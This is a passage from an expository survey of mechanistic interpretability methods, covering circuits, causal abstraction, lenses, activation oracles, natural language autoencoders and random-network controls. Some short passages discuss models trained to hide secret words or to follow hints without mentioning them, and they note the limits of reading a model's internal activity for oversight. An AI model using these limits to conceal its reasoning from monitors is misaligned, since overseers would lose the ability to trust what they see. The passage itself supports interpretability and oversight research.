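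To be faithful, the circuit must perform about as well as the whole model when researchers knock out everything else. The circuit scored 0.46 below the model's 3.56, keeping 87% of its performance.

A circuit can pass this test and still omit part of the mechanism. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, either of which is enough to give the right answer. A researcher who finds only one of them will measure perfect faithfulness. Completeness reveals the omission by requiring the circuit and the model to behave similarly when researchers remove the same parts from both. If they remove every part of the circuit they found, that circuit has nothing left, but the model still gives the right answer using the other copy. In symbols, |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small for every set K of parts of the circuit C, where M is the whole model.

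Minimality requires every part of the circuit to contribute. A part meets this requirement if removing it has an effect once some set of other parts has been removed. This condition allows for backups. If an explanation includes two identical circuits, removing a component from one has no effect until the other is gone.

The GPT-2 circuit passed the minimality test, though some parts contributed as little as 1% of the score. It did worse on completeness. There are too many possible sets K to test them all, and the circuit looked complete on randomly chosen ones, but a search for the most damaging sets found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score. A simpler circuit without the backup parts was about as faithful, which suggests that faithfulness alone is weak evidence.

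All three tests compare outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call agreement between outputs behavioural faithfulness, and distinguish it from explanatory faithfulness, in which the steps of the explanation also match the steps inside the network. For example, a pocket calculator and a child counting on her fingers may agree on every sum, but a description of how the calculator works would be a poor explanation of how the child gets her answers.

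### Matching the steps by swapping them

Causal abstraction tests whether a network's steps match those of a simpler model. The researcher proposes a simple model of the computation, says where in the network each of its steps takes place, and checks whether changing a step in the model has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers, each from 0 to 9. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two, stores their sum at some location L, and then adds the third.

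To test this, we can run the network on (4, 5, 6) and save the activations at L, which should represent 9. We then run it on (1, 2, 3), but replace the activations at L with the saved ones. If the hypothesis is right, the output will be 9 + 3 = 12 instead of 6. If L holds only the first number, the output will be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. If L contains the sum but the rest of the network does not use it, the output will stay at 6, even though a probe would find the sum at L.

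With 1,000 possible inputs, there are a million ordered pairs to try. If every swap gives the predicted answer, and a similar test works for the third number, the simple model is a causal abstraction of the network. In practice some swaps fail, so researchers report the proportion that succeed, called interchange intervention accuracy.

Geiger and colleagues applied the method to networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences such as "every baker eats no bread". A network based on the language model BERT got 88% of a hard test set right, and a simpler one got 46%. Swaps showed that the BERT network partly followed the tree of logical steps used to generate the correct labels, but revealed no such structure in the simpler network. Geiger and colleagues offered this as a reply to those who, like Lillicrap and Kording, doubt that such explanations are possible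 for complex networks. The method succeeded here, though on artificial sentences built from templates.

The method's results depend on how researchers translate activations into the variables of the simple model. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which tests the language model Alpaca, allows only linear translations, in which each variable corresponds to a set of directions in the space of activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that if any translation is allowed, then under fairly weak assumptions every network matches every algorithm perfectly. In experiments, flexible translations reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained networks with random parameters. A high score therefore means little unless the translation is simple. But allowing only linear translations could miss information that a network stores nonlinearly.

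### A network that adds by turning

The best-understood trained transformer does addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so 70 + 60 = 130 wraps around to 17. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained this network, which has one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons, on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. Its dimensions give it about 226,000 parameters, nearly 18 for each possible pair, so it had ample room to memorise the answers.

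It learned a method instead. For a few frequencies k, it treats each number n as a turn through the angle wn, where w = 2πk/113. Turning by a and then by b has the same effect as turning by a + b, and a full turn changes nothing, so the wrap-around takes care of itself. The network never stores the angles themselves, only their sines and cosines, and it computes in three stages:

1. The embedding, the table that turns tokens into vectors, supplies the sines and cosines of wa and wb.
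2. The attention heads and the MLP combine them, using

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

3. The output tables score every candidate answer c by computing

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns. This happens when c equals a + b modulo 113.

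Take 70 + 60 with k = 14, so that each unit is a turn of about 44.6°. After dropping full turns, 70 is at 242.1° and 60 is at 156.1°. Their cosines are −0.468 and −0.914, and their sines are −0.884 and 0.405. The identities give

cos(w(a + b)) = (−0.468)(−0.914) − (−0.884)(0.405) ≈ 0.79

sin(w(a + b)) = (−0.884)(−0.914) + (−0.468)(0.405) ≈ 0.62

These are the cosine and sine of 38.2°, which is also the angle for 17.

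One frequency is not enough, because 25 is at almost the same angle as 17. The network uses five and adds up their scores. The table shows the total scores for the right answer and three wrong ones, with each frequency weighted equally for simplicity.

| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
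| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

No wrong answer scores higher than 33 does. Only the right answer peaks at all five frequencies.

Nanda and colleagues had several kinds of evidence for this account. They found waves at these five frequencies throughout the parameters and activations. Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, approximated the table of weights that maps the neurons to the answers, with an error under 0.55% of the table's size. A fit using the five cosines in the table above explained 95% of the variance in the final scores.

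They also tested the account by changing the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the final scores made the loss much worse, while removing every frequency except those five cut the loss by 70%. They then replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas in sines and cosines. The loss rose by only 3%, and accuracy did not change. When they removed the ten directions from the neurons' output, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from random guessing.

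The network got its training examples right early on but failed on other sums until about 10,000 passes through the data, when it suddenly improved, a pattern called grokking. Using the explanation, Nanda and colleagues tracked the five frequencies during training and found that the network had been building the general method since about pass 1,400, which its answers alone could not have shown. The sudden improvement came later, as training removed what the network had memorised.

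Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that even this account described only the MLP's inputs and outputs, not how the neurons turned one into the other. They worked out the missing step for a related set of networks, which add modulo 59 and use a different method. These networks average the points for a and b on the circle, which gives a point in the direction of half the sum of their angles, and the MLP then doubles that angle by approximating an integral. Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle, and together the rectangles approximate the area under a curve, which is ⅔cos(w(a + b − c)).

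As with XOR, networks trained on the same task can learn different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that changing the training settings led to different circuits, and proposes one abstract algorithm that would cover them all. Until such a unifying account is confirmed, researchers can't assume that an explanation of one network applies to another, and have to check it each time.

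### Turning explanations into proofs

Experiments can only test the inputs and changes that someone thinks to try. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead used explanations to prove a minimum accuracy for a network. They trained 151 small transformers, with attention but no MLP, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. In their short explanation, the attention head gives about 3.4 times as much weight to a number as to the one just below it, and copies whatever it attends to.

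There are about 17 million possible inputs, few enough to test them all, and the networks are right on 99.92% of them. A good explanation of the networks should allow a proof of their accuracy that takes less computation. For example, the head outputs a weighted average, so if the network is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on sequences that mix them. This leaves well under a million cases to check. Shorter proofs use more of the explanation. The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

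| Method of proof | Calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use how attention grows with the size of a number | 2 million | 70.2% |

The guarantee gets weaker because a proof has to assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. An ablation experiment might replace an unexplained part with its average value, but a proof has to use the most harmful value possible. Gross and colleagues found that small errors with no apparent pattern were the main obstacle. These errors mostly cancel out in the network, but nobody has a short explanation of why, so the proof must allow for all of them adding up. The worst case grows with each component the errors pass through, and this network has only one layer.

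*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents proofs as a general way to grade an explanation's accuracy and simplicity. Proofs can also settle disputes between explanations. Two research groups had published different accounts of how small networks learn to combine permutations (reorderings of a set of objects). In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues tried to turn both accounts into proofs for permutations of five objects, and neither gave a useful guarantee. They then found structure that both groups had missed. Proofs based on their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained, and took a third of the time needed to try every input. For the other 55%, the guarantee was weaker or useless.

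More recently, *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) used network verification software to find circuits that provably agree with the model over a whole region of inputs, not just at the points tested. But as of August 2026, both this approach and proofs of accuracy worked only on small models because they are hard to scale to modern transformers, according to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026).

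Size is an obstacle to proving that a network behaves correctly, and so is the need for an exact statement of what the network should do. Such a statement is easy to write when the task is to find the largest of four numbers, but nobody has a formal definition of a helpful or honest answer. Even a perfect method of proof would therefore apply only to the parts of a chatbot's behaviour that people can formally define.

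### A small chip that neuroscience could not explain

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the standard methods of neuroscience on the MOS 6502, the 3,510-transistor processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip, mapped all its connections and written a simulator that gives the state of every transistor at every moment. Jonas and Kording used the simulator to start up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

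They first removed transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study brain damage. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped only one game, because they do simple jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, that only that game happened to need during start-up. A careless researcher might wrongly conclude that one of these transistors was specialized for Donkey Kong.

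Other methods gave similarly misleading results. Some transistors switched on more often when the latest pixel on the screen had a certain brightness, although they had no direct role in setting it. A statistical method for finding which regions influence others got some connections right but missed an obvious one. Another method, which reduces the activity of all the transistors to a few patterns, detected the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. These are real parts of the design, but finding them did not explain how the chip processes information.

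Jonas and Kording could tell that the methods had failed because they knew what a good explanation of the processor looks like. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out on numbers held in a few registers. One of its units does arithmetic, using adders made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Students learn this explanation every year, and it includes hardly any individual transistors.

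So researchers can fail to understand a system even when it is small, completely recorded and open to any experiment. The problem in this case was the methods, not the system's size. They mostly produced descriptions of what parts respond to and lists of parts that matter, which are among the weaker kinds of understanding.

The study shows that a small system can be hard to understand, but it does not show that a large one is no harder. It also tested the methods under difficult conditions. Jonas and Kording say they could have learned more from removing transistors if the chip had been repeating a single mathematical operation instead of running a whole game. Nanda and colleagues had that advantage because their network did only one thing. They also knew the mathematics of the task, so they could recognise the sines and cosines they found.

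A language model has neither advantage, because it does many things with the same parameters, and for most of them nobody knows in advance what the right algorithm would look like. Nanda and colleagues add that their analysis took a great deal of manual work, and that larger models use more and bigger circuits for much harder tasks. They conclude that researchers would need to automate the work to analyze larger models this way.

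## Instruments for reading and changing a network's internal activity

Researchers can study a running network by recording its activations and working out what information they contain, or by changing the activations and observing how the output changes. Jonas and Kording's experiments on the microprocessor showed that both approaches can mislead even when the system is small, so researchers need to know what each instrument measures.

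A language model that completes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8" has probably worked out that the animal is a spider, although the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The prompt comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026), an Anthropic study of Claude models.

To see how the instruments work, suppose the residual stream at the last token, halfway through a model, has three numbers instead of thousands. The numbers in this example are made up.

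- On the spider prompt, the activation is (2, 0, 3).
- On a matching prompt about an ant, it is (0, 2, 0).
- The rest of the model scores the answer "8" at twice the first number and the answer "6" at twice the second. It ignores the third.

The softmax function turns scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The spider prompt gives scores of 4 and 0, so the probability of "8" is 98%.

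### Probes

A linear probe looks for one property in an activation h by computing

p = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z = w·h + b

Here w holds one weight for each number in the activation h, w·h is the sum of those numbers multiplied by their weights, and b is a constant. To train a probe, researchers record activations on many prompts whose labels they know, such as "spider" or "not spider". They fit w and b to most of these activations and test the probe on the rest.

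In the example, a probe with w = (0, 0, 1) and b = −1.5 puts the probability of a spider at 82% on the spider prompt and 18% on the ant prompt. It gets both right but relies entirely on the third number, which the rest of the model ignores. Its accuracy wouldn't reveal this, because a probe only reads the model's activity.

A flexible probe may also compute part of the answer itself instead of reading it from the activations. For example, a large network trained to predict an animal's number of legs from the activations may simply have learned facts about animals during its own training, so researchers usually keep probes simple. They also have to choose a property and label examples of it first, so a probe cannot reveal a property they had not thought of.

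### Ablation, patching and steering

Ablation switches off part of an activation, for instance by setting it to zero or to its average value. If the first number in the example is set to zero, both answers score 0, so the model is equally likely to give either. This shows that the first number affects the answer, but not what it represents. If an ablation has no effect, another part of the network may have taken over, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) calls the "hydra effect".

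Activation patching copies an activation, or part of one, from one run into another, as in the swaps that test causal abstraction. In this example, researchers can copy values from the run on the ant prompt into the run on the spider prompt. Copying only the third number leaves the answer at "8", which shows that the probe was wrong, while copying the first two changes the answer to "6".

Patches have to be narrow to be informative. Copying the whole residual stream at the last token just before the output would change the answer in any transformer, because everything that determines the next word passes through that point. Narrow patches can mislead too. Méloux and colleagues cite work in which patching a few directions activated a pathway other than the one under study, and the results can depend on details of the experiment.

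Steering adds a vector to an activation:

h′ = h + αv

The vector v is a direction and α sets the strength. A common way to find v is to subtract the average activation on one set of prompts from the average on another. With one prompt in each set, subtracting the spider activation from the ant activation gives v = (−2, 2, −3). The table shows what each intervention does to the spider prompt.

| Intervention | Activation | Score for "8" | Score for "6" | Probability of "8" |
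|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 0, 3) | 4 | 0 | 98% |
| Ablate the first number | (0, 0, 3) | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Patch the third number | (2, 0, 0) | 4 | 0 | 98% |
| Patch the first two numbers | (0, 2, 3) | 0 | 4 | 2% |
| Steer with α = 0.25 | (1.5, 0.5, 2.25) | 3 | 1 | 88% |
| Steer with α = 0.75 | (0.5, 1.5, 0.75) | 1 | 3 | 12% |

A patch that replaces the whole vector uses an activation the model actually produced, but steering can move the activation far from any of those. With α = 3 the activation is (−4, 6, −6), which is unlike either original, and a real model pushed that far may produce nonsense. Almost any large enough push will change the output somehow, so a steering result is stronger evidence if a random vector of the same length does not have the same effect.

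### The logit lens and the Jacobian lens

A lens needs no labelled examples and can surface concepts that nobody was looking for. At the end of a transformer, the model rescales the final vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax then gives the probabilities of the next token. The logit lens applies the same steps to the vector h_ℓ from an earlier layer ℓ:

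logit lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

The logit lens gives a ranked list of words for every layer and position. It works fairly well in late layers, but it assumes that all layers use the same directions for the same things. Suppose the output step reads "web" from the first of two numbers and "spider" from the second, but a middle layer stores "spider" in the first number and later layers move it to the second. If the middle layer contains (2, 0), the logit lens will wrongly show "web".

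The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for this by estimating what the later layers do. For each layer, Gurnee and colleagues compute a matrix

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Each entry is a slope, which measures how much one number in the final vector changes when one number at layer ℓ changes slightly. The average covers 1,000 prompts, every position t where the change could happen, and every position t′ from there onward. The lens then applies the matrix before the output step:

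J-lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

In the two-number example, J_ℓ swaps the numbers, turning (2, 0) into (0, 2), and the lens correctly shows "spider". If J_ℓ changes nothing, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

Including later positions matters because models often retrieve information before it is needed. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, gives the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At "Jordan", the model retrieves basketball, Chicago and the other facts it has stored about him, before the prompt shows which one is needed. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word at that point but likely to appear soon after. According to the review, this accounts for most of the J-lens's measured advantage over the logit lens.

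An older method, the tuned lens, also fits a matrix for each layer, but trains it to predict the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to show the answer before the model has computed it. On the spider prompt, such a matrix might learn that activations involving spiders and legs usually lead to "8", and show "8" at a layer where the model has only computed "spider". The J-lens avoids this because it measures the effect of a small change instead of a correlation.

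Making a J-lens also takes little compute. The review reports that ten prompts work almost as well as 1,000, and that a lens for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters took about an hour on eight graphics processors, using four prompts. The J-lens did worse on small models. In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, the logit lens outperformed it at all 11 layers of GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 medium. The cause may be the models' small size, a problem with the method, or both. A large parameter count does not seem to stop the J-lens from working.

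### Anthropic's J-space

The J-lens assigns each token in the vocabulary a direction in the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of all positively weighted sums of a few of these directions, usually at most 25. It accounts for no more than 10% of the variation in activations at any layer, yet much of the models' reasoning appears to depend on it.

On the spider prompt, the J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. To test whether the model was using it, they put the directions for "spider" and "ant" side by side in a matrix V and measured how much of each the activation contained, c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. They then exchanged the two amounts:

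h′ = h + V(swap(c) − c)

Everything in the activation outside these two directions stayed the same. The model's top answer changed from "8" to "6". On 50 prompts with a similar unspoken step, swaps produced the predicted new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swapping the animals took effect earlier than swapping "8" for "6" directly, by about 17% of the model's depth. This is evidence against the objection that the animal swap changes the answer only because the direction for "spider" contains a bit of "8", since both swaps should then work at the same layers. The review finds this persuasive, although in its own replication on a smaller Qwen model, the two kinds of swap were about equally effective on some prompts.

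Another experiment compared the J-space with the rest of the activation. For 90 prompts, Gurnee and colleagues built a vector for the unspoken concept without using the J-lens, by averaging activations over other prompts that implied the same concept. Only 10–15% of this vector's variance was inside the J-space. Swapping that part redirected the answer 61% of the time, compared with 28% for swapping the rest. When they held the concept's J-space part fixed during the second swap, its success rate fell to 6%, so the part outside the J-space had most of its effect through the J-space.

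Some processing does not go through the J-space. When researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in the passage's language. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Suppressing the J-space left the model able to write and parse text but impaired its more complex reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues compare this to the global workspace theory of the brain, in which a small amount of information becomes available to many processes at once. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, see several close similarities.

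Because so much happens outside the J-space, an innocent-looking readout does not show that a model is doing nothing else. The lens can also identify only concepts that are single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It lists concepts without showing how they relate, and its readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. According to the review, the lens is clearly useful for generating hypotheses but less useful for confirming them. One reader of the review tested a published lens on a model that had learned to follow hints without mentioning them. The lens scored 0.746 at detecting this, compared with 0.690 for a method based on word frequencies. The difference was below the threshold for success that the reader had set in advance.

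### Models that describe activations in words

LatentQA, a method from 2024, trains a language model to answer questions about activations, much as it can already answer questions about a text. The training uses questions whose answers researchers already know. For example, they tell an assistant to talk like a pirate, record its activations during a conversation, and train a second model to answer "What is the assistant's tone?" from the activations alone.

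Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this to a much wider range of questions. An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model it will describe. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens, and after the second layer, the researchers add a recorded activation v to the vector h at each placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ v/‖v‖

The bars denote the length of a vector. Dividing v by its length and multiplying by the length of h makes the added vector as long as h, the vector already there, whichever layer v came from. The oracle trained on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about an assistant's instructions, yes-or-no questions about texts, and exercises in predicting up to 20 tokens before or after the recorded ones. Training took 10 hours of processor time for a model with 8 billion parameters, and 90 hours for one with 70 billion,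 on somewhat better processors.

One test used models trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, researchers taught models invented facts about fictional people, then gave the oracle activations from a prompt containing only a person's name. It answered questions such as "What is this person's favorite food?" correctly about 14% of the time for open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. An untrained copy of an open model scored about 5%. These results show that the oracle can extract facts that are not in the prompt, but most of its answers were wrong. It also answers when it is guessing, because it was not trained to express uncertainty.

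Natural language autoencoders do not need questions with known answers. As Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe them, one model, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a text z. Another, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to recover the activation. Training reduces the average of

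‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and reinforcement learning makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely. Both models first train on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to the activation, because without this step the verbalizer produces gibberish. Autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale where 0 means always guessing the average activation and 1 means perfect recovery.

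A good reconstruction does not guarantee a true description. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that training scores each text against a single activation, so the text doesn't have to rule out other accounts of that activation. A text that repeated the prompt word for word could score well without explaining anything. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) states the objection in its title. A text can identify an activation without explaining it, much as a fingerprint can identify a person without showing what they are thinking.

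### Telling a true report from a plausible one

The descriptions often contain false statements. An autoencoder given a text about Korean historical records wrongly described it as mentioning a particular chronicle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were right more often than specific details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. On average, deleting a true claim also hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this effect was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. All these checks concern claims about the text, which can be compared with the text itself, so they do not directly show how often claims about the model's thinking are true.

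The most common worry is text inversion. An activation contains much information about the nearby words, so a describing model could reconstruct the text and answer as if it had been given the transcript. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that this makes oracles hard to evaluate. The paper proposes training on better conversations and using activations from several layers at once, but predicts that the largest gains will come from replacing the training task in which the model guesses nearby tokens.

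One way to rule out text inversion is to keep the text the same and change the model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) ran identical prompts through models trained to hide the words "moon", "ship" and "snow". The descriptions named the right secret at 14% to 27% of positions, whereas a method that only recovered the prompt would have given the same answer for all three models. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of the secret-keeping version, which removes much of what the shared text contributes. Descriptions of the difference revealed the word for most of the models tested. A similar check, in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026), keeps a list of candidate concepts fixed and swaps the activation.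 If the concepts' ranking stays the same, it cannot come from the activation.

Researchers can also test a description by editing it and seeing how the model's output changes. When Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the autoencoder's description suggested that the model planned to end on "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. About half the time, the new line ended with a word like "mouse" or "house". In a second experiment, a system prompt rewarded even numbers although the user had asked for an odd one. Steering with an edit that changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced more odd answers than steering with a random vector. This is stronger evidence than the rhyme experiment, because the edit did not mention the answer it produced.

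*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes tests with known answers for Qwen3-8B. In one, the model had to judge a blogger's age, a book's period or a writer's native language. It was nearly always more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text, so the activations contained knowledge it could not express when asked. Claude Opus 4.8, a far stronger model, did much better from the text alone. An overseer with a more capable model might therefore learn more by having that model read the transcript.

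A harder test was to explain why the model had made a mistake. The model was given 31 multiple-choice questions, in which a black square marked the right option 30 times and a wrong option the last time. If the model chose that wrong option, the researchers removed the square to find out whether the square had caused the error. The autoencoder's score on this test stopped improving after the first fifth of its training, and changes that helped on most other tests did not help here. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in different circumstances. They cite a finding that several activation-based methods, including these autoencoders, were no better than a plain transcript for predicting whether an edited prompt would change a model's behaviour.

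They also found that more training could make descriptions less useful. Later in training, descriptions mentioned plausible mathematical techniques less often, even as reconstructions kept improving. In a final phase, another model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. A short phase of this made descriptions more accurate, but a longer one made them vague and full of hedges.

### Convincing explanations of random networks

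In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found areas of its brain that seemed to respond, because it tested a large number of small regions without correcting for the number of tests. If there are no real effects and an analysis runs 1,000 tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it will find about 50 false effects.

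Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability has a worse version of the same problem. Its equivalent of a dead salmon is a network with random parameters, which has learned nothing. They randomised BERT's parameters and then fed it 300 film reviews. Some activation patterns correlated with whether the reviews were positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. They cite similar results for heat maps of important pixels, sparse autoencoders, circuits and causal abstraction.

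Correcting for the number of tests removes the false correlations but not the probe's success, which has a different cause. Even in a random network, each word has its own vector, and random layers scramble these vectors without erasing them. A probe can therefore still detect that a review contained "awful", but this information was already in the input rather than computed by the network.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the corresponding experiment with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as sums of a few features. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some versions kept their trained parameters, others had random ones, and a control received fresh random noise in place of each word's vector. A language model explained each of 100 features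 per autoencoder, based on examples of text where the feature was active. It then used the explanation to judge whether other examples correctly marked the words where the feature was active.

In the largest model, explanations of the trained and random networks scored about equally well, while those of the noise control scored near chance. In the smallest model, explanations of the random networks scored lower than those of the trained one. At least in this model family, a high score is therefore weaker evidence of learned features in a larger model, which is a concern for interpreting large models by automatic scoring.

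Features from the random networks mostly responded to one word or a few, at every depth. In the trained networks, features responded to a wider range of words in later layers, as one would expect if they were becoming more abstract. Sparse autoencoders had found real patterns in both kinds of network, but the standard score did not distinguish learned concepts from individual words. Heap and colleagues recommend comparing every result with a random network and measuring how abstract the features are.

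### Controls

Méloux and colleagues turn the comparison into a statistical test. Researchers apply the same method to the trained network and to B randomised copies, and count how many copies, n, score at least as well as the trained one. The p-value is

p = (1 + n) / (B + 1)

If none of 100 random networks matches the trained one, the p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. If 30 do, it is about 0.31, and the result could easily be a false positive.

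Probes for sentiment beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer of the trained BERT, but at no layer did they do significantly better than probes on the random networks. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better only in the middle layers. The researchers also reran a well-known experiment in which probes predict the latitude and longitude of places from a model's activations. In a small Pythia model, the word vectors explained about 45% of the variation in location before any layer had processed them. The word vectors come from training, so this information was learned, but the layers had not computed it. By the final layers, the trained model was clearly ahead of versions with random layers, so its layers had added some geographic information.

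The right control depends on the claim. The table gives some of the controls Méloux and colleagues list, with the question each can help answer.

| Control | Question |
|---|---|
| Randomise all the parameters | Did training create this structure? |
| Randomise the layers but keep the word vectors | Did the layers add anything? |
| Use a partly trained version of the model | When in training did it appear? |
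| Shuffle the labels | Would the method also find a pattern in meaningless labels? |

Several of these controls need at most one run of the model, so they are practical even for very large networks. With only 20 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

This criticism applies less to interventions that redirect a model's answer than to probes or feature scores. A random network does not answer "8" to the spider prompt, so there is no correct answer for a swap to change. Causal methods have a different weakness: several incompatible explanations may fit equally well. Random controls cannot distinguish between them, because each may fit the trained network far better than a random one. Méloux and colleagues think this is the deeper problem. In their example of a network with two redundant pathways, the criteria of faithfulness and simplicity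 could not single one out, but changing components one at a time could. When no available experiment can distinguish between the explanations, they want researchers to report all of them.

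## Superposition and the search for better units than neurons

Any short description of a network has to divide it into parts, and the neuron is the obvious part to try first. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that the nonlinear function in an MLP acts on each neuron separately, which makes training more likely to align meaningful properties with single neurons. Nothing in the residual stream has this effect. Rotating all its vectors and adjusting the surrounding parameters to match would leave the model's answers unchanged, so there is no reason to expect its individual numbers to mean anything.

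Even in MLPs, many neurons were hard to describe. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages that browsers send to websites). Neurons that appear to respond to several unrelated things like this are called polysemantic, while a monosemantic neuron responds to only one. A polysemantic neuron is a poor unit of analysis because its activation does not show which of its triggers is present.

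Under the superposition hypothesis, each feature has its own direction, which is a pattern of activity across many neurons. The directions overlap slightly so that the network can fit more of them. With ten times as many features as neurons, the average neuron must take part in at least ten patterns, so it will look polysemantic. A researcher who knew the directions could still read the features separately.

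### How many directions fit

A space with 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2 small's residual stream, has room for at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but many more if they only have to be nearly perpendicular. The usual measure of overlap is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 0 when they are perpendicular and 1 when they are the same. Luisto (2025), in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, used a computer to search for sets of directions with as little overlap as possible. The table gives the largest cosine, ignoring sign, between any two directions in the best set Luisto found.

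| Number of directions | 32 dimensions | 128 dimensions | 768 dimensions | 2,048 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 3,000 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 8,000 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

In 768 dimensions, 8,000 directions fit with every pair between about 85° and 95° apart. Better sets may exist, but only up to a point. For n directions in d dimensions, the largest overlap can never be smaller than the Welch bound:

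√((n − d) / (d(n − 1)))

For 8,000 directions in 768 dimensions this is 0.034, so the best possible arrangement has a largest overlap somewhere between 0.034 and 0.082.

The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions. University of Washington lecture notes prove this by choosing directions at random. A coin toss sets each of a direction's d coordinates to +1/√d or −1/√d. The cosine between two such directions is the average of d random ones and minus ones, which mostly cancel. By a standard bound on coin tosses, the chance that the cosine exceeds ε in size is at most 2e^(−dε²/2), so about e^(dε²/4) directions can have pairwise cosines below ε in size.

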